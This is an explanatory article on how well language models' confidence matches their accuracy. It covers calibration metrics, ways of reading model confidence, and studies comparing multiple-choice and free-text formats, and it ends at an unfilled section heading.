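# Calibration of language models on multiple-choice and free-text answers

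## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is read

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to the model's answers and the share of those answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. Anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check depends on this agreement. A model can be well calibrated when it picks from a list of answers but poorly calibrated when it has to write the answer itself.

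In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model "Who was the first president of the United States?" in several formats. In the multiple-choice format, the question comes with lettered options (Barack Obama, George Washington, Michael Jackson) and the model replies with a letter. The two wrong names are called distractors. In the free-text format, the model gets only the question.

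With the list, the model only has to choose among three candidates instead of producing the name itself, and weak knowledge of American history is enough to rule out two of them. The options also raise the chance that a blind guess is right from almost zero to one in three. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), the prompt for questions with options also guarantees that one of them is correct, which is information the question alone doesn't provide.

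Free-text answers are also harder to grade. Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing two letters, but grading free text requires deciding whether "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" both count. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ignore capitalization and punctuation, then accept an answer if it equals a reference answer or if either string contains the other. They also try a stricter rule that requires an exact match. Chhikara uses a second language model to sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Different grading rules can give the same answers different accuracies, and because calibration compares confidence with accuracy, the choice of rule can change the measured calibration.

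### Calibration, overconfidence and the reliability diagram

The usual formal definition predates chatbots. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote it down for classifiers of images and documents. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

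If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, as should 30 out of 100 at 0.3 and 95 out of 100 at 0.95.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. In an example from Chhikara, a model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The right answer is Michio Sugeno. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets seven of every hundred answers wrong at 93% confidence, so only the error rate over many questions can show that a model is miscalibrated.

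*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the definition of calibration depends on the distribution of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on arithmetic, and measuring its calibration on a mix of the two gives a third result.

A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Both averages are taken over the whole set of answers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence, of which three are right, and five at 0.5, of which four are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so it is not overconfident by this measure, even though its accuracy is 0.6 on the answers given at 0.9 and 0.8 on those given at 0.5.

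A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so the points for a perfectly calibrated model fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Every answer may have a different confidence, so researchers group the answers into bins (0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on) and plot one point or bar per bin. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap at 0.3 may come from only four answers out of a thousand.

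### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and puts the missing counts back in. For $n$ answers sorted into bins, with $n_b$ answers in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

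An example with ten answers shows how to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). Five answers have a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three of them are right, so that bin has a gap of 0. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The largest gap in any one bin, which Guo and colleagues call the maximum calibration error, is 0.3. They recommend watching it where a single poorly calibrated range of confidence could do harm.

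The choice of bins is a convention. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The choice can matter a good deal in small samples. For instance, putting the ten answers from the cancelling example above into one wide bin reduces their ECE from 0.3 to 0.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ of each answer and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

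$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. In the worked example, each right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.285. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25 no matter which answers were right, so by this measure the ten confidences are worse than no information.

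The Brier score is bad even though half of the answers were perfectly calibrated, because it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here confidence doesn't separate them at all, since the model is right three times out of five at either level. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The ten answers include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 of them and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, which is chance level.

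Conversely, a model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers ten questions, getting five right with a confidence of 0.95 each and five wrong with a confidence of 0.85 each. Every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average confidence is 0.9 while the accuracy is 0.5, and the answers at 0.85 are never right. The table compares this case with the worked example and with a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 and is right half of the time.

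| Ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, three right; five at 0.6, three right | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Five at 0.95, all right; five at 0.85, all wrong | 0.45 | 0.3625 | 1 |
| Ten at 0.5, five right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model in the middle row has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it is probably the best choice. A user who learned to discard every answer scored below 0.9 would never accept a wrong answer from it. Its confidence scores are inaccurate but correctly ordered, so a correction that raises 0.95 and lowers 0.85 would fix them. The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten answers the same score, so the scores don't show which answers to check. Rescaling can't fix this, because equal scores stay equal. Neither ECE nor AUROC can replace the other, so both belong in any report of results.

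### Four ways of reading confidence

All of these formulas start from a known confidence. Classifiers of the kind that Guo and colleagues studied output one probability per class, and the largest is the confidence. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and there are at least four ways to get a confidence for an answer from them.

**Answer probability** is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the tokens of the answer. For an answer $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, after a question $q$, it is a product:

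$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The probability of an answer string is the product of its token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It measures how likely the model is to write that exact string after that exact prompt. If the answer is the letter B, the string is a single token, and its probability is the probability of that choice. In free text, the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so each can have a low probability even when the model puts all its probability on Paris.

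An answer's probability also falls as the answer gets longer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate that a sequence of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each has an overall probability of about 0.000014. Kim and Kang therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which would be 0.8 here at any length. This makes long and short answers comparable, but the geometric mean is not the probability of any event, and its definition does not tie it to the share of answers that are correct.

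To measure **P(True)**, the researcher shows the model the question again with a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of the "true" option. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method for answers the model had written itself. It also needs token probabilities, but only for one token. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares several confidence methods, describes requesting the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens and converting the one for "True" into an ordinary probability. P(True) is meant to measure how likely the proposed answer is to be correct, which is closer to what a user wants than the probability of a string.

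P(True) turns a free-text answer into a multiple-choice question with two options, true and false. This avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings, but the model evaluates only a single candidate, which it generated itself, with no alternatives for comparison. Kadavath and colleagues suspect that this makes the judgment harder, because a model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

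**Sampled confidence** is the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that have the same meaning. Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, its confidence in Fincher is about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

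Nakkiran and colleagues put this more formally. A function $B$ maps each string to a class of answers with the same meaning, and the probability of class $k$ is the sum over all strings in it:

$$\pi_q(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} P(z \mid q).$$

The class with the largest sum is the graded answer, and that sum is the confidence. Summing over every possible string is infeasible, so researchers estimate the sums from a limited number of samples. With ten samples, the estimated confidence can only be a multiple of 0.1.

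The method needs no token probabilities, but it does need many sampled answers and a way to decide which of them agree. Nakkiran and colleagues use another language model to reduce each answer to a short form. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such consistency methods as effective but computationally intensive. They measure how concentrated the model's answers are, so a model that has firmly learned a falsehood might repeat it 95 times out of 100 and score 0.95. Grouping the answers is trivial in the multiple-choice format, and if the model replies with a bare letter at its normal sampling settings, the share of B's approaches the probability of the token B as more answers are sampled. Two of the four readings, answer consistency and token probability, are therefore nearly the same in that format, though they differ widely in free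 text.

**Stated confidence**, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes about its own answer. It is the easiest kind to get because it works with any model that can follow the instruction and requires no access to the model's internals. Chhikara asks for an answer and a score from 0 to 100 in one reply, for both multiple-choice and free-text questions. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* instead presents the question with the model's full response, asks in a separate step how likely that response is to be correct, and divides the score by 100.

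Stated confidence is meant to be the model's own report of how sure it is. But the model samples this report token by token, like the rest of its output, so a second run may give a different number. The report may also be calibrated for the wrong reason. Keeling and Street discuss a point from earlier work on stated uncertainty, that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

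Their paper is mainly about whether any of these techniques measures a credence, a real degree of belief inside the model. They think it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the techniques may fail to track credences even if they exist. Someone who only wants to know which answers to check can leave that question open, because calibration compares numbers with outcomes, and a number can be well calibrated without corresponding to any inner state. Good calibration under one way of reading a model's confidence is weak evidence that the model "knows what it knows" in general, since another way of reading its confidence in the same answer may give a quite different number.

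A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without the answer format and the method used to read the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues report that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, based on the probabilities the models assign to the letters of options they can see. A 90% confidence that the same model states beside a free-text answer is a different measurement and has to be tested separately.

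## The same questions with and without answer options

Comparing a model's score on a multiple-choice test with its score on a different free-text test reveals little about the effect of format, because the questions also differ. A fairer experiment asks the same questions with and without answer options and measures confidence the same way both times. Chhikara did this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one clear answer.

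SimpleQA comes without options, so Chhikara had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write three distractors for each question. These had to be wrong but plausible, of the same type as the right answer (dates for a date question, for example) and about as specific. The model being tested answered each question once without options and once with the right answer and the three distractors in random order, stating its confidence both times. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. Human graders who checked a small sample mostly agreed with its grades (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82).

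An early version of the study covers six models on SimpleQA. The published version extends the comparison to nine models and adds two other sets of factual questions, FaVIQ and TriviaQA. These are the SimpleQA results for the six models:

| Model | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | ECE with options | ECE without | Not attempted, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 35.1% | 0.037 | 0.450 | 7.9% |
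| GPT-4-turbo | 65.4% | 20.4% | 0.165 | 0.612 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 8.5% | 0.320 | 0.750 | 6.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 5.6% | 0.367 | 0.799 | 18.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.0% | 4.8% | 0.361 | 0.810 | 21.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.6% | 5.5% | 0.367 | 0.799 | 33.3% |

All six models were much better calibrated when the same questions included answer options. GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error in both formats, but it was nearly perfectly calibrated with options and had an average gap of 45 points without them.

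The last column covers answers the grader marked as not attempted, meaning they were vague or evasive and contained no error. The accuracy figures count these answers as not correct, so GPT-4o's 35.1% is 1,520 out of all 4,326 questions, not out of the ones it tried. With options, the models leave at most 1.8% of questions unattempted (Gemma-2-9B). Chhikara does not specify whether the ECE includes unattempted answers, so any calculation that combines the two columns has to allow for both possibilities.

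### Accuracy fell and confidence stayed

ECE can rise because confidence went up, because accuracy went down, or both. Chhikara gives no mean confidence, but the published figures put limits on it. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and ECE is the same sum with every gap made positive, so

$$\bigl|\text{conf} - \text{acc}\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)\Bigr| \le \text{ECE}.$$

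With options, GPT-4o's mean confidence was therefore between 0.70 and 0.77 (0.734 ± 0.037). Without options, it was at most 0.351 + 0.450, or about 0.80. If the ECE leaves out unattempted questions, accuracy on the rest is 38.1% and the upper limit rises to 0.83.

The true mean confidence reaches the upper limit only if the model is overconfident in every bin. Chhikara describes GPT-4o as systematically overconfident without options, and the reliability diagram suggests that its mean confidence was close to the limit. If so, removing the options cut accuracy by 38 points without reducing mean confidence, which may even have risen by about three points. The lost accuracy would then account for 38 of the 41 points by which ECE increased.

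For the smallest models, this conclusion doesn't depend on the diagram. A bin can't be underconfident by more than its own accuracy, so if a model is right only 5% of the time, underconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of its ECE. The rest must come from overconfidence. Without options, LLaMA-3-8B was right on fewer than one question in twenty, and this limit puts its mean confidence between 0.76 and 0.86, or between 0.75 and 0.87 if unattempted answers are left out.

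Accuracy and ECE add up to a similar number in every row of the table, from 0.80 to 0.86 without options and from 0.77 to 0.82 with them, even though accuracy ranges from 5% to 73%. A model that stated a confidence of about 0.8 on every question would produce this pattern. If this explains the pattern, GPT-4o looks well calibrated with options partly because its accuracy there happens to be close to the confidence it states regardless of the question.

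That can't be the full explanation for GPT-4o, because Chhikara finds that the model's accuracy follows its confidence fairly well between 70% and 100% when the questions include answer options. But Chhikara gives no AUROC that would settle the question.

The prompts may also explain why confidence changed little between formats. Both contain the same example scores (91, 87, 81, 66 and 25), and a model that relied on those examples would state similar numbers in both formats. Confidence might change more if the prompts had no examples.

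### Guessing, recognition and elimination

Answer options raise accuracy partly by allowing lucky guesses. If GPT-4o kept every answer it got right without options and guessed blindly on the rest, it would get a quarter of the remaining 64.9% right, for a total of about 51%. Its actual accuracy with options was 73.4%, so guessing explains 16 of the 38 points it gained, and something else the other 22.

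The other factor is probably a mix of recognition and elimination. With recognition, a model that can't produce a name may still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives when it appears in the prompt. With elimination, the model can rule out some distractors and choose among the remaining options. A list also excludes wrong answers that the model would otherwise write. In the earlier IEEE award example, a list without Geoffrey Hinton would have stopped the model from naming him, even if it had no information about Michio Sugeno.

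Chhikara also counts how often the options helped and how often they did harm. For GPT-4o, they helped on 1,569 questions and harmed on 137, a net gain of 1,432. But the model answered 1,656 more questions correctly with options than without. The other 224 presumably come from the 341 questions that it had not attempted without options, and the counts for the other five models leave similar gaps. If "helped" means that a wrong answer became right, the counts can be used to calculate the share of wrong answers that became right with options and the share of right answers that became wrong.

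| Model | Accuracy if it guessed on all it had missed | Actual accuracy with options | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 73% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 65% | 59% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 47% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29% | 45% | 41% | 28% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29% | 44% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 46% | 43% | 29% |

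Blind guessing among four options would correct 25% of the answers that models got wrong without options. Ruling out one wrong option before guessing would correct 33%, and ruling out two would correct 50%. The four smaller models correct between 33% and 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo correct more than 50%, so they must have recognized the right answer to many of these questions when they saw it.

These figures show that the smaller models were more easily distracted by answer options than the larger ones, contrary to Chhikara's conclusion. Chhikara looks at all the answers that changed when options were added and finds that 8% of GPT-4o's went from right to wrong, compared with 4% to 6% for the other models. But GPT-4o had 1,520 right answers without options, while LLaMA-3-8B had only 207. Adding options turned 9% of GPT-4o's right answers wrong and about 30% of LLaMA-3-8B's.

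The claim that small models gain disproportionately from options is true only of relative gains. GPT-4o-mini's rise from 8.5% to 47.4%, for example, is an increase of 460%. In percentage points, five of the six models gained between 38 and 40, and GPT-4-turbo gained the most, at 45. Guessing also accounts for more of the small models' gains, including about 24 of LLaMA-3-8B's 39 points.

How much recognition contributes depends on how good the distractors are. A language model wrote these, and it may have left clues that a person writing an exam would avoid, such as a right answer that is oddly specific beside three generic ones. Showing models the options without the question would measure how much such clues help. Without that test, the gain beyond guessing is an upper limit on what the models know about the subject.

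Calibration improved on every type of question when answer options were given. Averaged over the six models, ECE fell from 0.72 to 0.22 on questions about people and from 0.64 to 0.32 on questions about places. The drops for dates (0.72 to 0.28) and numbers (0.72 to 0.32) were in between. Chhikara explains that models confuse people with similar names, and a list of options clears up the confusion. Place questions were already easier without options, so there was less to gain.

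GPT-4o's pooled ECE of 0.037 with options is also less impressive when broken down by question type. Its ECE was 0.05 on dates, 0.13 on numbers, 0.07 on people and 0.04 on places, so the pooled figure is lower than nearly all of its parts. Some of the difference is sampling noise, which inflates ECE in smaller groups. The rest arises because, among answers with the same stated confidence, the model was overconfident on some types of question and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel when pooled. Someone who used the model only for questions about numbers would see an ECE more than three times the pooled figure.

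### Whether seeing alternatives lowers confidence

Options might also improve calibration by giving the model something to compare its answer with, which it lacks when it rates that answer in isolation. Making other possible answers explicit might lower its confidence, even on questions where its choice stays the same.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give a reason to expect this. They propose that overconfidence often comes from suggestibility, where a model that knows little about a claim becomes more confident in it because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model may report high confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also report high confidence when asked about a different year. They found more suggestibility on claims where the models were less accurate.

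Their remedy is to have the model write its own distractors, state a confidence in each one separately, and divide its confidence in the original answer by the total. Suppose a model gives its answer 0.9 and gives two incompatible alternatives 0.6 and 0.5. The corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.0 = 0.45. If it gives the alternatives only 0.05 each, the corrected confidence is 0.9. The division brings confidence down most where the model would have accepted almost anything. (The full method also uses the consistency of the model's repeated answers.)

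*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews mixed results from simply asking models to list alternatives. It cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models gave several guesses with a probability for each, which reduced calibration error. In another experiment, models had to give candidate answers probabilities that added up to 1. This lowered the Brier score and the ECE on several datasets with a closed set of answers, and small models benefited more. But on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, it made both scores worse for the small model Qwen3-4B. When models rate several candidates at once, the ratings often add up to more than 1 and overconfidence remains.

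In all of these methods, unlike in the multiple-choice format, the model has to generate the alternatives itself, and the right answer may not be among them.

Any such effect is small in Chhikara's data. If mean confidence was near its upper limit in both formats, adding options lowered it by three to six points for five of the six models and left GPT-4-turbo's unchanged. The idea predicts a drop, but these figures compare upper limits rather than measured confidence, and differences this small could come from how far each model fell below its limits. Accuracy changed by about 40 points, so a model whose confidence was unaffected by the alternatives would show almost the same improvement in ECE.

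*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on the effect. The study instructed models to give every listed option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, which is a very direct way to make them consider the alternatives. On 86 five-option logic problems from the American law school admission test (LSAT), GPT-4o gave its chosen option an average probability of 86% and was right 36% of the time.

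### Difficulty as a rival explanation

That LSAT result, with options, resembles GPT-4o's result on SimpleQA without them. Accuracy was 36% on the LSAT and 35% on SimpleQA, ECE was 0.50 and 0.45, and mean confidence was 0.86 and probably about 0.80. Perhaps format affects calibration only by making questions easier or harder, and any other change in difficulty would have the same effect.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show a similar pattern, called the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as difficulty changes. Overconfidence therefore grows as questions get harder, and accuracy exceeds confidence when they are easy enough.

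Michael and colleagues tested eleven models for this effect in a preregistered study, which means that they fixed their planned analyses in advance. GPT-4o's results on their four tests with fixed answer choices show how much calibration can vary when the options never go away:

| Test | Choices | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 4 | 96.9% | 92.0% | 0.05 |
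| SAT English (reading passages) | 4 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 2 | 85.3% | 93.3% | 0.08 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 5 | 36.0% | 85.6% | 0.50 |

Accuracy varies by 61 points across the tests and mean confidence by 14, and ranking the tests by confidence gives an order that hardly matches their ranking by accuracy. However, the tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so this comparison has the same flaw as comparing answer formats on different questions.

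To change difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states how confident it is that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the same question easier. The true probability comes from US life tables. For a guess $k$ and a margin $r$, given a starting age $a$ and sex $s$, it is

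$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the probability of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. There is no grader and no luck in the outcome, since each guess has a known chance of being right.

The models were overconfident at the one-year margin, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident at the twenty-year margin, where confidence was 80.5% and the probability was 92.0%. The question format was the same throughout, so difficulty alone can turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

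Models differed widely in how well they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. The study measures this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and a slope near 1 means that it barely changes. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The five models that the study classes as reasoning models averaged 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six chat models.

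Some of that advantage may come from memorization. The life tables are public, and a second model judged that 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from GPT-o3, clearly used specific values from them. But almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did, and these models' slopes were still only 0.180 and 0.327. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of memorized values.

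The pattern also appears on questions that aren't about lifespans. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), stated confidence minus accuracy was higher on hard tasks than on standard ones for all twelve models. It rose from 0.108 to 0.372 for the GPT model, and from −0.025 (slight underconfidence) to 0.196 (overconfidence) for the Claude model.

Difficulty may also explain the exception in Chhikara's results. On TriviaQA, which is much easier for strong models than SimpleQA, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had slightly higher ECE with options than without. Chhikara calls this paradoxical, but it would be expected if stated confidence stays near 80% to 90% while accuracy changes. When accuracy without options is below that range, adding options raises it toward confidence, and ECE falls. When accuracy is already in that range, adding options raises it above confidence, and ECE rises because the model is underconfident.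 GPT-4o was underconfident in this way on the SAT reading questions, with 93% accuracy and 79% confidence. Separating the TriviaQA error into overconfidence and underconfidence would test this explanation directly.

Most of the format effect in Chhikara's experiment looks like a difficulty effect. Removing the options makes a question harder, but stated confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy does. Format still matters in practice, because a user who applies a multiple-choice calibration score to free text will be misled just as much whether the cause is format or difficulty.

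Models also seem to lower their confidence even less for missing options than for other kinds of difficulty. GPT-4o's slope of 0.604 on LifeEval means its confidence fell by roughly 40 points for every 100 points of lost accuracy. At that rate, the 38 points it lost on SimpleQA would have lowered its confidence by about 15 points, to around 0.6, but its confidence without options was probably close to 0.80. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tasks, and the SimpleQA confidence is estimated from a bound.

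A plausible reason is that LifeEval states the difficulty in the question: guessing a death to within one year is clearly harder than guessing it to within twenty. A question without options contains no such cue. The model would have to notice that the answer it is about to write came from weak knowledge, which an overconfident model fails to do. Neither study separated the two effects by comparing questions with and without options that a model gets right equally often. An experiment could do this by pairing hard questions with options and easier ones without.

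### Medical exam questions with the options removed

A second paired comparison points in the opposite direction. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used CARE-MI, a Chinese benchmark on maternity and infant care. Its questions come from medical exam datasets, and each has a multiple-choice, a true-or-false and a long-form version.

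The comparison covered both accuracy and confidence. To compare accuracy, three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and ChatGLM-6B) were given 100 of the questions in both formats, and people graded the long answers. All three were more accurate with options. Picking the right option did not reliably show that a model could write the right answer. The correlation between being right in one format and being right in the other was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B and 0.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

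The token probabilities needed for the confidence comparison were available only for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its ECE was 0.426 on four-option questions, 0.304 on long-form answers and 0.276 on true-or-false questions. Li and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is the less reliable format, the opposite of what Chhikara found.

The study's design makes this a weak counterexample. In the tests that varied the number of options, the right answer was always last, and Li and colleagues had found that models prefer certain positions, often the first. In their test of option order, GPT-3.5-turbo got 20.3% of the CARE-MI questions right when the answer was last, less than the 25% expected from guessing. When the order of the options pushes accuracy below chance, almost any level of confidence will look too high.

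The confidence calculation also treats the two formats differently. The researchers asked each question several times, took the average token log-probability of each distinct answer, kept up to four distinct answers and rescaled their scores to add up to 1. For multiple choice, they then added up the scores of answers that matched the same option. Long answers that agree in substance but differ in wording can remain separate and split the total, which lowers the confidence in each. Since GPT-3.5-turbo was overconfident, lower confidence would reduce its long-form ECE even if the model were no better at judging its answers.

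Finally, they sorted the answers to 344 questions into 100 bins. With only a few answers in a bin, its accuracy varies widely by chance, and this variation raises the ECE. Some of this instability shows in the ECE with options, which was 0.426 with four options, 0.329 with three and 0.414 with two. As they removed options, the ECE fell steadily on another dataset of grade-school science questions and rose on a set of Chinese exam questions.

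Chhikara measured the confidence that models stated, while Li and colleagues measured answer probabilities. Whether removing the answer options makes calibration look better or worse may depend on which measure is used. A model that always states about 80% confidence will look worse calibrated whenever its accuracy drops. Answer probabilities can fall along with accuracy when the options are removed, because the model spreads its probability over more possible answers and more ways of wording them.

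A related design avoids the wording problem by asking the model to judge a single proposed answer without listing other options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does this in its open-ended tasks. This design tests how a model rates an answer rather than how it writes one.

### Newer models

Chhikara tested six models from 2023 and 2024, and Li and colleagues tested models from 2023. More recent calibration scores exist, but each covers only one format, so they don't show how calibration changes when the answer options are removed.

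Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The newer models did much better on some of the material that GPT-4o did badly on. On the LSAT problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 96.5% and an average confidence of 98.0%, for an ECE of 0.01. GPT-o3 had the same accuracy but a confidence of 81.5%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, had an accuracy of only 41.9% and a confidence of 80.9%.

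On these problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 differ much more in accuracy (55 points) than in confidence (17 points). A low calibration error on a test that a model has nearly solved is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves on questions it can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.15 on true-or-false trivia, where it was 99% confident and 85% accurate.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random answers. Greater accuracy alone has not made stated confidence trustworthy. Measuring how much a newer model's calibration depends on seeing answer options requires testing that model on the same questions with and without them.

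## Answer probabilities when the answer is a letter and when it is a sentence

Chhikara's comparison used stated confidence, which hardly changed when the answer options were removed. Answer probability works differently in the two formats and is simpler when the answer is a letter.

When the answer is a letter, researchers read the model's probability for each letter as the next token and rescale the results to add up to one:

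$$P(k) = \frac{p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}.$$

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives B a probability of 0.72, the other three letters a total of 0.08, and other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, the remaining 0.20. Counting only the four letters, the confidence in B is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Unlike in free text, each option has exactly one token, and the four letters include every answer that could count as correct.

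### Base models and lettered options

The evidence for good calibration on multiple-choice questions comes largely from Kadavath and colleagues. They tested four base models, which are trained only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from BIG Bench (a large collection of varied tasks), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (long reading passages) and LogiQA (logic problems). The largest models were well calibrated on all of these.

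Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples from the same test, though someone with a new kind of question may have no such examples. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a similar gap between a stronger and a weaker model on American medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

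By default, BIG Bench lists the options without letters, and the model has to write out the one it chooses. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration in this format than when the same options had letters.

They also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks. On LogiQA, which was difficult for the models, the large models' letter probabilities were low enough to match their accuracy. Stated confidence, by contrast, stayed high on hard questions in the experiments of Chhikara and of Michael and colleagues. Difficulty therefore makes a model overconfident only when its confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy, and the letter probabilities of a large base model do fall.

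The way base models learn gives a reason to expect this. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, B is right 70% of the time and A 30%. If the model gives B a probability of $q$ and A the rest, its average penalty is

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1 - q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The best strategy is to give each letter a probability equal to how often it is right.

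### "None of the above"

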